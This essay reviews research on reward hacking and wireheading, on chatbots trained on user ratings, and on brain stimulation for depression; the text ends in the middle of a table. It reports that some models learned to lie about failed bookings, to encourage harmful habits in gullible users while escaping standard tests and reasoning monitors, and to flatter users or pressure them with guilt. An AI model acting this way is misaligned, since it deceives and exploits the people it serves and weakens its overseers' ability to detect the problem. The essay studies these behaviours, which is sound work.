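Doctors disagree about how widely stimulating the brain's reward system risks compulsive use. Helen Mayberg told Nautilus that it would produce patients who "demand more and more current". Thomas Schläpfer, who treats depression by stimulating a pathway in that system, had never seen even mild mania in his patients. Their worst reaction to too much current was a tingling, as if they'd had too much coffee. Stimulation near a reward circuit therefore doesn't always cause compulsive use, which probably depends on the site, the patient's condition and who controls the current.

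### How strong the argument is

The argument for wireheading assumes that a machine pursues one score above everything else, that a shortcut is available, and that the machine is capable enough to find the shortcut and use it without being stopped. Suppose that overwriting the retired man's ratings gives the machine a score of 10, but engineers will switch it off if they catch it, leaving it with 0. The choir gives it 7. Cheating then has the higher expected score only if its chance of success exceeds 70%. A machine with a 60% chance will choose the choir. If an upgrade raises that chance to 80%, the machine will cheat, although its objective hasn't changed. Good behavior in tests is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how a machine will behave once it becomes more capable.

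Loosemore denies that an intelligent machine would behave like this. He thinks the scenarios assume a rigid logical system that never doubts its conclusions, when any capable machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong. If its programmers objected that they hadn't meant electrodes, it should take that as evidence of a mistake. He expects future machines to work more like human minds, in which many weak constraints operate together and no single goal statement decides everything.

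Modern language models are much closer to Loosemore's picture than to a logical system, and they usually interpret requests sensibly. But Africa and Ting's models were neural networks too, and their grades still rose when training rewarded high grades. A programmer's protest is good evidence of what the programmer wants, but it changes what a machine does only if the machine has been trained or designed to take those wishes into account.

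Loosemore has a stronger point about constraints. Yudkowsky suggests that a machine whose objective is to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approve of its plans. Loosemore asks why a machine instructed to consult them before acting would do this without asking first. He is right that a rule against acting without permission differs from a goal of maximizing approval. A machine that reliably followed the rule would have to ask before rewiring anyone's brain, though it could still influence the answer by how it asked.

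Today's systems meet these assumptions to very different degrees. An implant that follows a fixed threshold can't look for shortcuts. A music recommender can only choose songs, so it can't overwrite a listener's ratings unless engineers give it access to them. An AI agent that can edit files might overwrite the ratings if engineers left the log unprotected, so false readings are already a practical engineering problem. A chatbot can alter people's standards through conversation alone, though more slowly and less reliably than rewiring a brain would.

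Electrodes are much harder for a machine to use, because it would need surgeons and a patient who agreed or was forced. But people may choose them for themselves. The essay *Wireheading* quotes the Dalai Lama telling neuroscientists in 2005 that he would be "the first patient" if a riskless electrode could free him of negative emotions, as long as it didn't impair his intelligence or critical mind. The thalamic electrode would have failed a similar test, because the woman who had it lost her family life and her health.

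## Do systems rewarded by users' reactions learn to manipulate them?

A chatbot trained on users' ratings can get higher ratings by influencing the people who give them. In experiments with simulated users, language models trained this way soon learned to lie and to encourage harmful habits. The evidence from real products is less direct. People tend to give flattery high ratings, and at least one company's chatbot became more flattering after the company added users' ratings to its training.

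### A test for manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) divides manipulation into four parts. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has *intent* if its behavior is consistent with planning to reach an objective. This criterion separates systematic patterns from accidents and doesn't imply consciousness. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. *Harm* means that people end up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

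Researchers can look for the first two by studying the system itself. Suppose a chatbot makes its user feel guilty for logging off. An auditor could compare the scores of paired replies, as in an audit for flattery, to see whether training rewards this. The auditor could then change which replies earn reward, retrain the chatbot and see whether its behavior changes accordingly. Covertness and harm are harder to establish because they depend on the user. People often misunderstand how a system works, and asking them whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires judging what would have happened without the chatbot and whether that would have been better.

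Carroll and colleagues quote Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes this "hidden influence" view as the most influential in the field, but warns that covertness is only a proxy for manipulation and sometimes misleads. A user who feels guilty at "please don't leave me" may see exactly what the message is for and stay anyway. Conversely, tutoring software can choose the order of math exercises without pupils noticing how this affects them, and few people would object.

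A system would therefore count as manipulative under a practical test if training rewards it for influencing people, it influences them reliably, and it does so by hiding something from them or exploiting a weakness. This test would not measure how much harm results.

### Training on simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated its users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, then collected new conversations. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations of four kinds.

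| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for doing it | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | To say that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
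| A user's political opinion shows in their question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, so it isn't very surprising that the chatbot learned it. The result was more worrying when the researchers mixed two kinds of user in the therapy chats. Some had profiles suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging their bad habits. The others were independent and rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage their bad habits while advising everyone else properly. It still singled them out when their profiles didn't say they were gullible, so it must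 have been using other cues.

A simple calculation shows why a few gullible users are enough for a chatbot to learn manipulation. Suppose sensible advice scores 1 point with an independent user and 0 with a gullible one, while harmful advice scores 0 with an independent user and 1 with a gullible one. If 2% of users are gullible, a chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice averages 0.98, and one that gives everyone harmful advice averages 0.02. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and gives harmful advice only to gullible users averages 1. Targeting raises the average by only 0.02, but training adjusts the chatbot using individual conversations, and harmful advice scores a full point more in each conversation with a gullible user. A company watching only the average would see satisfaction rise slightly.

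This chatbot meets the practical test for manipulation because training rewarded it for influencing users, its behavior depended on which users rewarded it, and it exploited those who were easiest to sway. Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed the same even when all users were gullible, and when only 2% were, the scores were no different from the original model's.

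### Safety data and model judges

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed examples of safe behavior into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy chats, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. But the chatbot did score better on the standard tests, so a company could have concluded that it had fixed the problem.

The researchers then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking chats, filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about failed reservations. The chatbot instead learned to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather, a trick which the judge detected less reliably. In the therapy chats, filtering removed much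 of the overtly harmful material, but the chatbot still learned to give harmful advice from the borderline cases that remained.

The researchers also had a chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, after training it with users of whom 10% were gullible. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such text may not reflect how a model produces its answer, so it is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate. Still, a monitor looking for openly malicious reasoning would usually have found none.

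### How far the result carries over

No real people took part. The researchers picked situations where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that determined how simulated users would rate the replies. They concede that the smoking example is unrealistic, because real people who try something harmful will not reliably have a good time and reward the chatbot for it. They argue that only a small minority of real users would need to give ratings like these to produce the result. That seems plausible, but other rewards a company uses in training may counteract the effect, and real users may be harder for a chatbot to tell apart.

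Testing this on real users would mean repeatedly exposing vulnerable people to a chatbot that is learning to exploit them. *CogManip* (2026), a later test of manipulation over several turns, also had a language model play the user to avoid harming anyone. The best evidence from people that Williams and colleagues cite is a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. A model usually knows nothing about its paid rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on most raters. A companion chatbot that remembers its user's divorce and money worries could tailor its manipulation to her.

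### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, is the best-documented case in a widely used product. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous version.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. In a trial before release, a small group of users seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

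This supports the claim that rewarding approval produces flattery, since OpenAI did not want to release a sycophantic model and its own rules discouraged sycophancy. But it doesn't prove that the ratings caused the flattery. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not publish a comparison with the same update without the new reward. It also said that memory made the flattery worse in some cases. Nothing in its account suggests that the model singled out vulnerable users, although average ratings would not have revealed this.

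*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on "Love Reactions", which users can give to replies they like. Across ten past updates, a model's predictions of these reactions had a 0.95 correlation with the actual rate. Users who gave more of them were also more likely to keep using the product. But the developers warned that the model mainly captured positive tone, and wanted to combine it with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

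### Why flattery earns good ratings

Rewarding users' approval would discourage flattery if users disliked it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether users dislike it. They first compared 11 language models, including the since-superseded GPT-4o, with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than the advisers. The comparison also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

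Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. Those who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to consult it again. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who got the endorsing chatbot apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got the disapproving one.

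In another experiment, participants read the same kinds of reply and were told that either a human or an AI had written them. They trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much, so labeling a chatbot as an AI may do little to protect people. Participants also often described flattering chatbots as objective or fair. They knew they were talking to a machine but didn't recognize the flattery, so its influence was still covert.

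The experiments had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people more contrite. The "dependence" in their title refers to participants' stated willingness to return after a single session, not a lasting habit. All participants lived in the United States. The experiments didn't train any chatbots, so they show that flattery can win users' approval, which can serve as a reward, but not how much of the flattery in current models came from such rewards. Some of it may come from the human writing on which companies first train them.

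### What Claude's users rated highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in ordinary use by having Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude assessed whether each conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

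Distorted beliefs usually came from flattering agreement, which users typically asked for. Some repeatedly sought confirmation that relatives or government agencies were spying on them, and Claude gave it. Others had Claude write their messages to a partner word for word, and a few later said "it wasn't me". The risk was higher when users were distressed or isolated. This slightly resembles the targeting of gullible users, though people in distress may just ask for reassurance more often. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether Claude treats them differently when they make the same request.

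Users gave risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. The ratings covered whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, a company that trained directly on these ratings could end up rewarding risky conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which predicts which replies people will prefer and supplies the reward in training. Theirs was meant to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies took over the user's judgment about as often as replies picked at random. This is better than raw ratings would suggest, and it indicates that a broader reward can remove much of the pressure toward such replies. However, using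 the preference model didn't make them less common than chance.

### When users say goodbye

Many people tell their companion chatbot when they are leaving, which gives a company that earns more from longer conversations an obvious moment to intervene. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there. The rates were 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth, a mental wellness app called Flourish, never used such a tactic.

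One experiment tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a second experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Likelihood of quitting the app (0–100) |
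|---|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: the chatbot grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The hook made them curious, while other tactics provoked angry replies. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many kept answering out of politeness. The effect lasted less than a minute and a half on average, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when a companion uses these tactics every night.

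People stayed longest after the hook, yet they were no more likely to want to quit the app than after a plain farewell. A system trained to lengthen conversations without losing customers would therefore probably learn to use hooks and stop pleading, which would also make its manipulation harder to notice.

### Learned, copied or written in

De Freitas and colleagues tested the apps from outside, so they could not tell where the tactics came from. A company may have written them into a chatbot's instructions, or the model may have copied them from novels and other human writing, or learned them because they raised its reward. On some of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters, so a jealous boyfriend character that grabs the user's arm may just be following the description someone wrote for it. The results for Flourish show that a companion app can do without these tactics,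 but they don't show whether its competitors designed the tactics or produced them through training.

Researchers can separate learning from the other two explanations by comparing the same model before and after training, with the same instructions. Williams and colleagues did this, so their experiment is the clearest evidence that models can learn manipulation from user ratings. The GPT-4o case is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) summarizes work by Shen and colleagues that is relevant to goals designers write into a system. They found that AI agents pursuing hidden incentives could measurably shift people's beliefs in the short term during everyday conversations about advice.

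A law such as New York's can forbid a guilt-tripping reply whether it came from a company's instruction or from training, but the source affects how easily the company can stop it. The company can quickly delete an instruction, whereas a tactic that training rewards may return in a subtler form, as it did in the booking chats.

### Rewarding good feelings instead of approval

Most of this evidence is about users' approval, which is different from feeling good or being better off. The smoking example comes closest to testing what happens when a system is rewarded for how users feel. Its simulated users gave better ratings after an experience they enjoyed, so the chatbot was rewarded for leading them to it. A chatbot rewarded for its user's mood that evening would have had much the same incentive to leave out the dangers of smoking.

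None of these experiments rewarded a chatbot for people's well-being months later, which it might raise by slowly lowering their standards. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender can't make someone addicted in a single step, though it might over many. They add that platforms have considered training on long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait, and that slow manipulation would be harder to detect than clickbait. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two. However, the training was unstable, so the result probably reflects the method's limitations more than the level of risk.

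## What brain stimulation guided by mood signals has achieved

The first closed-loop implant for depression did not learn from its patient's responses. It therefore could not have learned to manipulate her, as a chatbot trained on ratings can learn to manipulate the people who give them. In *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021) report on the patient, a 36-year-old woman who had been severely depressed since childhood. Electroconvulsive therapy and several combinations of antidepressants had failed.

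### Building the loop

The researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had to find a brain signal that rose when she felt worse and a place where current made her feel better. Surgeons temporarily put ten electrodes in her brain, covering five regions on each side. For ten days the team used the electrodes to record brain activity and test different currents. She recalled events from her life, watched movies and used social media, partly so that her mood would vary.

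About five times a day, she rested for 15 minutes while the electrodes recorded, and then rated her symptoms. The researchers used her ratings to sort 35 of these recordings into high and low severity. They trained a statistical model to tell the two apart on 80% of the recordings, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times with different splits. Using only gamma power (the strength of fast electrical rhythms) in the amygdala, the model identified the right state with 77% accuracy.

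The best place to stimulate was the right ventral capsule/ventral striatum, a deep brain region involved in reward. Stimulation there improved her symptoms in 11 of 13 tests. The team had suitable brain recordings for only five tests, but amygdala gamma fell in the two where she improved and not in the other three. That is slim evidence, but it is consistent with using the signal to trigger treatment.

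Surgeons removed the ten electrodes and, in a second operation, implanted a stimulator that American regulators had approved for epilepsy. One lead recorded from the right amygdala and the other stimulated the right ventral capsule/ventral striatum. Until day 74 the device only recorded, while the researchers adjusted its detector. From then on, it delivered six seconds of stimulation at 1 milliamp, too weak for her to feel, whenever gamma activity crossed a fixed threshold within a two-second window.

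In the two months of recordings the team analyzed, the device detected the signal an average of 468 times a day. The researchers capped treatment at 300 bursts a day, a total of 30 minutes of current, because stimulation in the evening disturbed her sleep.

Her own rating of her depression fell from 77 to 23 by the next morning. Her score on a standard clinician-rated scale, where higher is worse, fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days and dropped below 10, which counts as remission, several months later. Scangos and colleagues cite a one-year remission rate of about 3.5% for such patients under ordinary treatment.

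This was still one person's recovery. The clinicians usually didn't know which stimulation she was getting, but sometimes they did. The team also didn't compare her months of treatment with a period of sham stimulation, and they say they weren't testing whether the treatment works in general.

It is also unclear how much the loop contributed. The device reached its daily cap of 30 minutes of current on 81% of days, at about 7:40 p.m. on average, after its counter reset at 7 a.m. On most days, then, she received the same amount of current, in bursts about two and a half minutes apart until the device reached the cap. A device running on a timer could have given her nearly the same treatment. The number of detections rose and fell with her symptoms from day to day, which is good evidence that the signal tracked her depression, but it doesn't show that she needed the current at those particular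 moments.

### Threshold control and learned control

We can write down everything this device does. Let $g_t$ be the gamma activity in the latest window, $\theta$ the threshold, and $n_t$ the number of bursts since 7 a.m. The device delivers a burst when

$$g_t > \theta \quad \text{and} \quad n_t < 300$$

The device delivers a fixed dose of stimulation when gamma activity exceeds a threshold that clinicians set. It doesn't check whether a burst helped, and if gamma stays high it delivers the same burst again. It also doesn't learn to maximize happiness, so it never tries 2 milliamps to test whether the patient prefers it.

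The researchers optimized the stimulation themselves beforehand. They compared sites, currents and burst lengths, partly by asking the patient how she felt, and she preferred a pair of electrode contacts whose effect she found pleasurable and energizing. But they wanted bursts that she would not notice. When they doubled the current, she could feel the stimulation, and in some tests it helped her less.

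A stimulator that follows a fixed rule can deliver the wrong amount of current when the brain signal changes. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Parkinson's disease, for which threshold-based stimulators have been in clinical use since January 2025. Over several weeks, the signal can drift outside the range that clinicians chose, for reasons nobody yet understands.

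This is one attraction of letting software learn the dose. Another is the sheer number of possible settings, since clinicians can vary the current, frequency and pulse width at every contact. Lampert, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, describe a method called *Bayesian optimization*. The software fits a model to the results so far, uses it to pick the most promising setting, tries that setting on the patient, adds the result and starts again. In one common version it picks the setting $x$ with the highest value of

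$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted benefit, $\sigma(x)$ is how uncertain the prediction is, and $\kappa$ controls how much the software favors settings it knows little about. Lampert and colleagues show the symptom scores of a depressed patient treated this way. They fluctuated while the software tried different settings, and after about 25 weeks they settled in the range of remission.

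An algorithm that learns the stimulation dose needs a score to optimize, and the choice of score matters much more than the choice of threshold in a fixed rule. Suppose the score were gamma activity in the amygdala. If gamma tracks mood only loosely, a fixed rule will deliver some bursts unnecessarily and miss some bad hours. A learning algorithm would search for the setting that lowered gamma most, which might suppress the signal while leaving the patient as miserable as before.

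If the score were instead a symptom questionnaire, the learner would stop once the patient had no symptoms, as would a device built to Mayberg's description. With a happiness rating, the learner would keep going, and it would not have settled on the 3 volts that the man in Tübingen and his doctor agreed on.

To help the software learn, the term $\kappa\,\sigma(x)$ makes it try settings whose effects are uncertain, and some of these will make the patient feel worse for a while. Lampert and colleagues add that patients' conditions and needs change over time, so the best setting may change while the software is searching for it.

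Designers can manage most of the risk by using a symptom scale as the score to optimize, putting hard limits on the current, and having a clinician approve each new setting. With those safeguards, a stimulation dose learned by an algorithm seems no more worrying than a psychiatrist adjusting a prescription. A more worrying system would adjust itself continually, without approval, to raise a rating of how good the patient feels.

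### Why continuous stimulation did badly in controlled trials

Doctors had treated depression with continuous stimulation for years before the UCSF implant, and patients often did well in studies where everyone knew the current was on. Two larger trials with a sham group had disappointing results. Krystal, Chang and colleagues summarize both in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*.

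One trial stimulated the ventral capsule/ventral striatum on both sides of the brain in 29 patients. Of those with the current on, 20% responded, compared with 14% of those with it off, a difference of about one person. ("Responding" usually means that the symptom score falls by at least half.) According to NEJM Journal Watch, the researchers had planned to enroll 208 people, and the blinded phase lasted four months. The other trial stimulated the subcallosal cingulate, a region that many researchers link to sadness, in 90 patients. The response rates were 20% with the current on and 17% with it off, and the trial stopped halfway because an interim analysis suggested that it would not succeed.

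Placebo responses can't be the main explanation for these trials' results, since only 14% and 17% of the sham patients responded and active stimulation did little better. *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* still lists strong placebo effects among the trials' lessons, and brain surgery and months of attention from specialists could raise patients' hopes.

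Krystal and colleagues blame the way clinicians chose the site and the dose. Each trial stimulated the same site in every patient, although depressed people differ in their symptoms and in the brain circuits involved. Clinicians had little to guide them in setting the current, because they adjusted it according to its immediate effects but expected real improvement only weeks later. A four-month comparison may also have ended too early if the benefit takes many months to appear.

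Some evidence supports the point about sites. Fleeting and colleagues report that the long-term response rate rose from about 50% to about 80% when surgeons used maps of each patient's nerve fibers to target the subcallosal cingulate. Those figures don't come from a comparison with sham stimulation. A multicenter trial called TRANSCEND is now testing the method.

Scangos and colleagues suspect instead that constant current weakens its own effect over time. Patients sometimes feel better within minutes when doctors first switch on a stimulator, but the improvement then fades. Short bursts might produce the improvement repeatedly.

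A simpler possibility is that stimulation at these sites helps only a minority of patients. Spontaneous recovery is unlikely to explain the good results in the open studies, because these patients have usually been ill for a long time. In the ventral capsule/ventral striatum trial, the average current episode had lasted 11 years. But patients and clinicians who know that treatment is being given may rate the same symptoms as milder.

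### Testing whether the timing matters

The woman with the first implant took part in PRESIDIO, a UCSF trial that should show whether stimulation triggered by a biomarker does anything that stimulation on a timer could not. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression (PReSiDio)*, the team plans to enroll 12 people. After the mapping and a period of adjustment, each patient goes through three six-week periods in random order. In one, the patient's own biomarker triggers the current; in another, the current is off; in the third, a sham biomarker triggers the current, so the bursts don't depend on how the patient is doing. Patients repeat all three periods after six months of treatment. Neither they nor the people assessing them know which period is which.

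Comparing the biomarker period with the period without current tests whether stimulation relieves depression, and comparing it with the sham biomarker period tests whether the timing matters. If patients do equally well in both periods with current, short bursts work and the sensing is unnecessary.

The trial admits only people whose symptoms vary measurably over three days, because a biomarker can't be found in someone whose mood never changes. So its results may not apply to people whose depression is constant.

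Progress has been slow. An early account in *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* reported that the first four patients had immediate relief that the team could reproduce at one or more sites, and that intermittent stimulation could lead to lasting improvement. By December 2025, Lampert and colleagues had described the mapping of five patients, and the registry still lists the trial as enrolling. The team has not yet published results from the blinded comparison.

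### A larger trial in Shanghai

The best recent evidence that stimulation relieves depression comes from a trial without a closed loop. In *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers predict therapeutic*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated 26 patients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, out of 524 screened. They stimulated the nucleus accumbens and the neighboring bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, which is involved in fear and anxiety. For at least six months, everyone knew the current was on, and clinicians adjusted the settings about every two weeks. At the last follow-up, after 19 months on average, 13 patients (50%) had responded, and nine of those (35% of the total) were in remission. Quality of life improved and disability fell.

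Each patient was then due to have two weeks of real stimulation and two weeks of sham, in random order. *Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis-Nucleus Accumbens Deep Brain Stimulation for Depression*, a preprint from the same trial, reports that patients scored 9.8 points better with real stimulation than with sham (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 13.5). This is a big difference, about the same as the average improvement of 10.1 points in the open phase.

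However, the patients could tell which condition they were in, and someone who has been well for months may feel worse just from noticing that the current is off. The comparison is also between continuing a treatment and suddenly stopping it, so the 9.8 points may include some effect of withdrawal. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than the confidence interval suggests.

In an earlier study of the same region, *No Consistent Antidepressant Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation of the Bed Nucleus*, eight patients tried four fixed settings without knowing which was on, and none of them responded. Several became agitated, but this stopped when the researchers changed the settings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the small sample and the lack of individual adjustment.

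The Shanghai team also looked for a signal that could control a future closed-loop device. Patients with weaker theta activity (a slow brain rhythm) in the bed nucleus before treatment tended to improve more. During the sham-controlled phase, the researchers compared theta activity in 110 recordings from nine patients with how the patients said they felt at the time. Theta had a correlation of 0.24 with anxiety, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, and no significant correlation with mood. A device triggered by this signal would therefore respond to anxiety, but rather unreliably.

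Patients who improve only during stimulation also depend on others to keep their device working. Fleeting and colleagues warn that when a trial ends, insurers may refuse to pay for maintaining an experimental device, and its manufacturer may stop making parts or go out of business. Lampert and colleagues cite an estimate of $75,505 for replacing an implant.

### DeepAxtiv

On November 24, 2026, a team at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou unveiled DeepAxtiv, a closed-loop system that chooses a site for each patient, reads symptoms from brain activity and adjusts the stimulation settings. According to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026), all six patients responded, five went into remission, and improvement began within one to eight weeks. The team compares this with an international average of 54% responding and 41% in remission, usually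 after one to two years.

There was no control group, and the team has not published a paper or said which depression scale it used. The team's leader founded the company that is commercializing the system, and the company plans to begin registration trials in 2027. Even if all six patients did respond, that result is statistically compatible with a true response rate as low as 54%, which is the average the team says it has beaten.

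The most interesting evidence comes from one patient, a 30-year-old woman who had been depressed for about eight years. She improved within a week and stayed fairly stable for more than 40 weeks. Her symptoms changed markedly when the team switched the current off and eased when they switched it back on. As Inside BCI points out, the team doesn't report that she was unaware of when the current was on or off.

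DeepAxtiv seems closer to learned control than the UCSF implant because its software changes the settings as well as the timing. The team's public descriptions don't specify what score the software is designed to improve or whether a clinician approves the changes.

The response rates in these studies differ enormously:

| Study | Patients | Blinded? | How clinicians chose the settings | Responded |
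|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral capsule/ventral striatum | 29 | Yes | By immediate effects | 20% (sham: 14%) |
| Subcallosal cingulate | 90 | Yes | By immediate effects | 20% (sham: 17%) |
| Bed nucleus, fixed settings | 8 | Yes | In advance | 0% |
| Shanghai, open phase | 26 | No | By adjusting them for months | 50% |
| DeepAxtiv | 6 | None reported | Individually, with software | 100% |

Patients did best in the studies where they probably knew the current was on, which suggests that expectations inflated the results. But researchers also worked hardest in those studies to find the right settings for each person, which could also explain the results. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to adjust the settings first and blind everyone afterward. The Shanghai team did this, but the blinding failed. PRESIDIO does it too, and its patients may find it harder to guess whether the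 current is on, at least if they can't feel the bursts.

For now, it is reasonable to believe that stimulation relieves severe depression in some people whom no other treatment has helped. It is much less certain how many people it helps, and nobody has shown that stimulation guided by a mood signal works better than stimulation on a timer.

### People who are not ill

None of these trials put an implant in a healthy person, and PRESIDIO's registry entry rules out healthy volunteers. The trials' main measures also could not have detected unusual happiness, because the best possible score on a depression scale means only that a person has no symptoms.

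Relief from depression is also different from pleasure. In Shanghai, depression and anxiety scores fell clearly, but the improvement in patients' capacity for enjoyment was not statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Patients whose enjoyment recovered tended to report larger gains in quality of life six months after surgery.

The nearest thing to a test on healthy people used no surgery. Psychiatric News' *Reward-Targeting Neuromodulation Protocol Reduces Depressive Symptoms* (2026) describes a technique that sends two fast currents into the head at slightly different frequencies, such as 1,000 and 1,010 cycles a second. Where they overlap, they add up to

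$$\cos(2\pi \cdot 1000t) + \cos(2\pi \cdot 1010t) = 2\cos(2\pi \cdot 5t)\cos(2\pi \cdot 1005t)$$

which is a fast wave that swells and fades ten times a second. Researchers can aim this slower pulse at reward circuits deep in the brain.

In one study, researchers gave 76 healthy volunteers either brain stimulation at ten or five pulses a second or a sham version, and had them play a learning game for money. Those who received ten pulses a second got better at learning which choices won money, but no better at avoiding losses. The stimulation changed how they learned from rewards, but it may not have made them feel any happier.

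The researchers then treated 69 adults who had some depressive symptoms but not enough for a diagnosis. A week after the last of three daily sessions, scores on a depression questionnaire had fallen 2.8 points more with ten pulses a second than with the sham. Five pulses a second did no better than the sham. Participants started at about 16 points, so the effect was modest, and nobody knows how long it lasts. The current followed a preset program and did not adjust to participants' moods.

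Pearce hopes to raise everybody's normal mood. Two patients who asked to feel happier show that electrical current can make a person feel wonderful for a short time, but both were ill, and neither case shows what months of such stimulation would do to someone who was well. Preliminary findings described by Fleeting and colleagues suggest it might even worsen mood. When electrodes were connected to a brain circuit involved in depression, severely depressed patients tended to improve, but patients who had not been depressed before tended to become depressed.

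## What recommenders do to users' feelings

A recommender, the software that selects which posts, videos or songs someone sees next, can reach millions of people in an afternoon. Researchers can therefore detect much smaller effects on feelings than in the depression implant trials, the largest of which had 90 patients. The average effects they have found are mostly small, and the clearest ones fade quickly, but averages can hide harm to a few people.

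### How a feed gets its order

A ranking system takes a pool of items, such as recent posts, and predicts how likely the user is to react to each one in various ways. It multiplies each prediction by a weight the company chose, adds up the results for each item and sorts the items by their totals. Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

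Suppose a feed has three posts to rank. For each it predicts $c$, the chance that the user will click, and $s$, the chance that she will say the next day that she was glad to see it. If $w$ is the weight on later satisfaction, the score is

$$(1-w)\,c + w\,s$$

With invented numbers, the scores look like this:

| Post | $c$ | $s$ | Clicks only ($w=0$) | Equal weights ($w=0.5$) | Satisfaction only ($w=1$) |
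|---|---|---|---|---|---|
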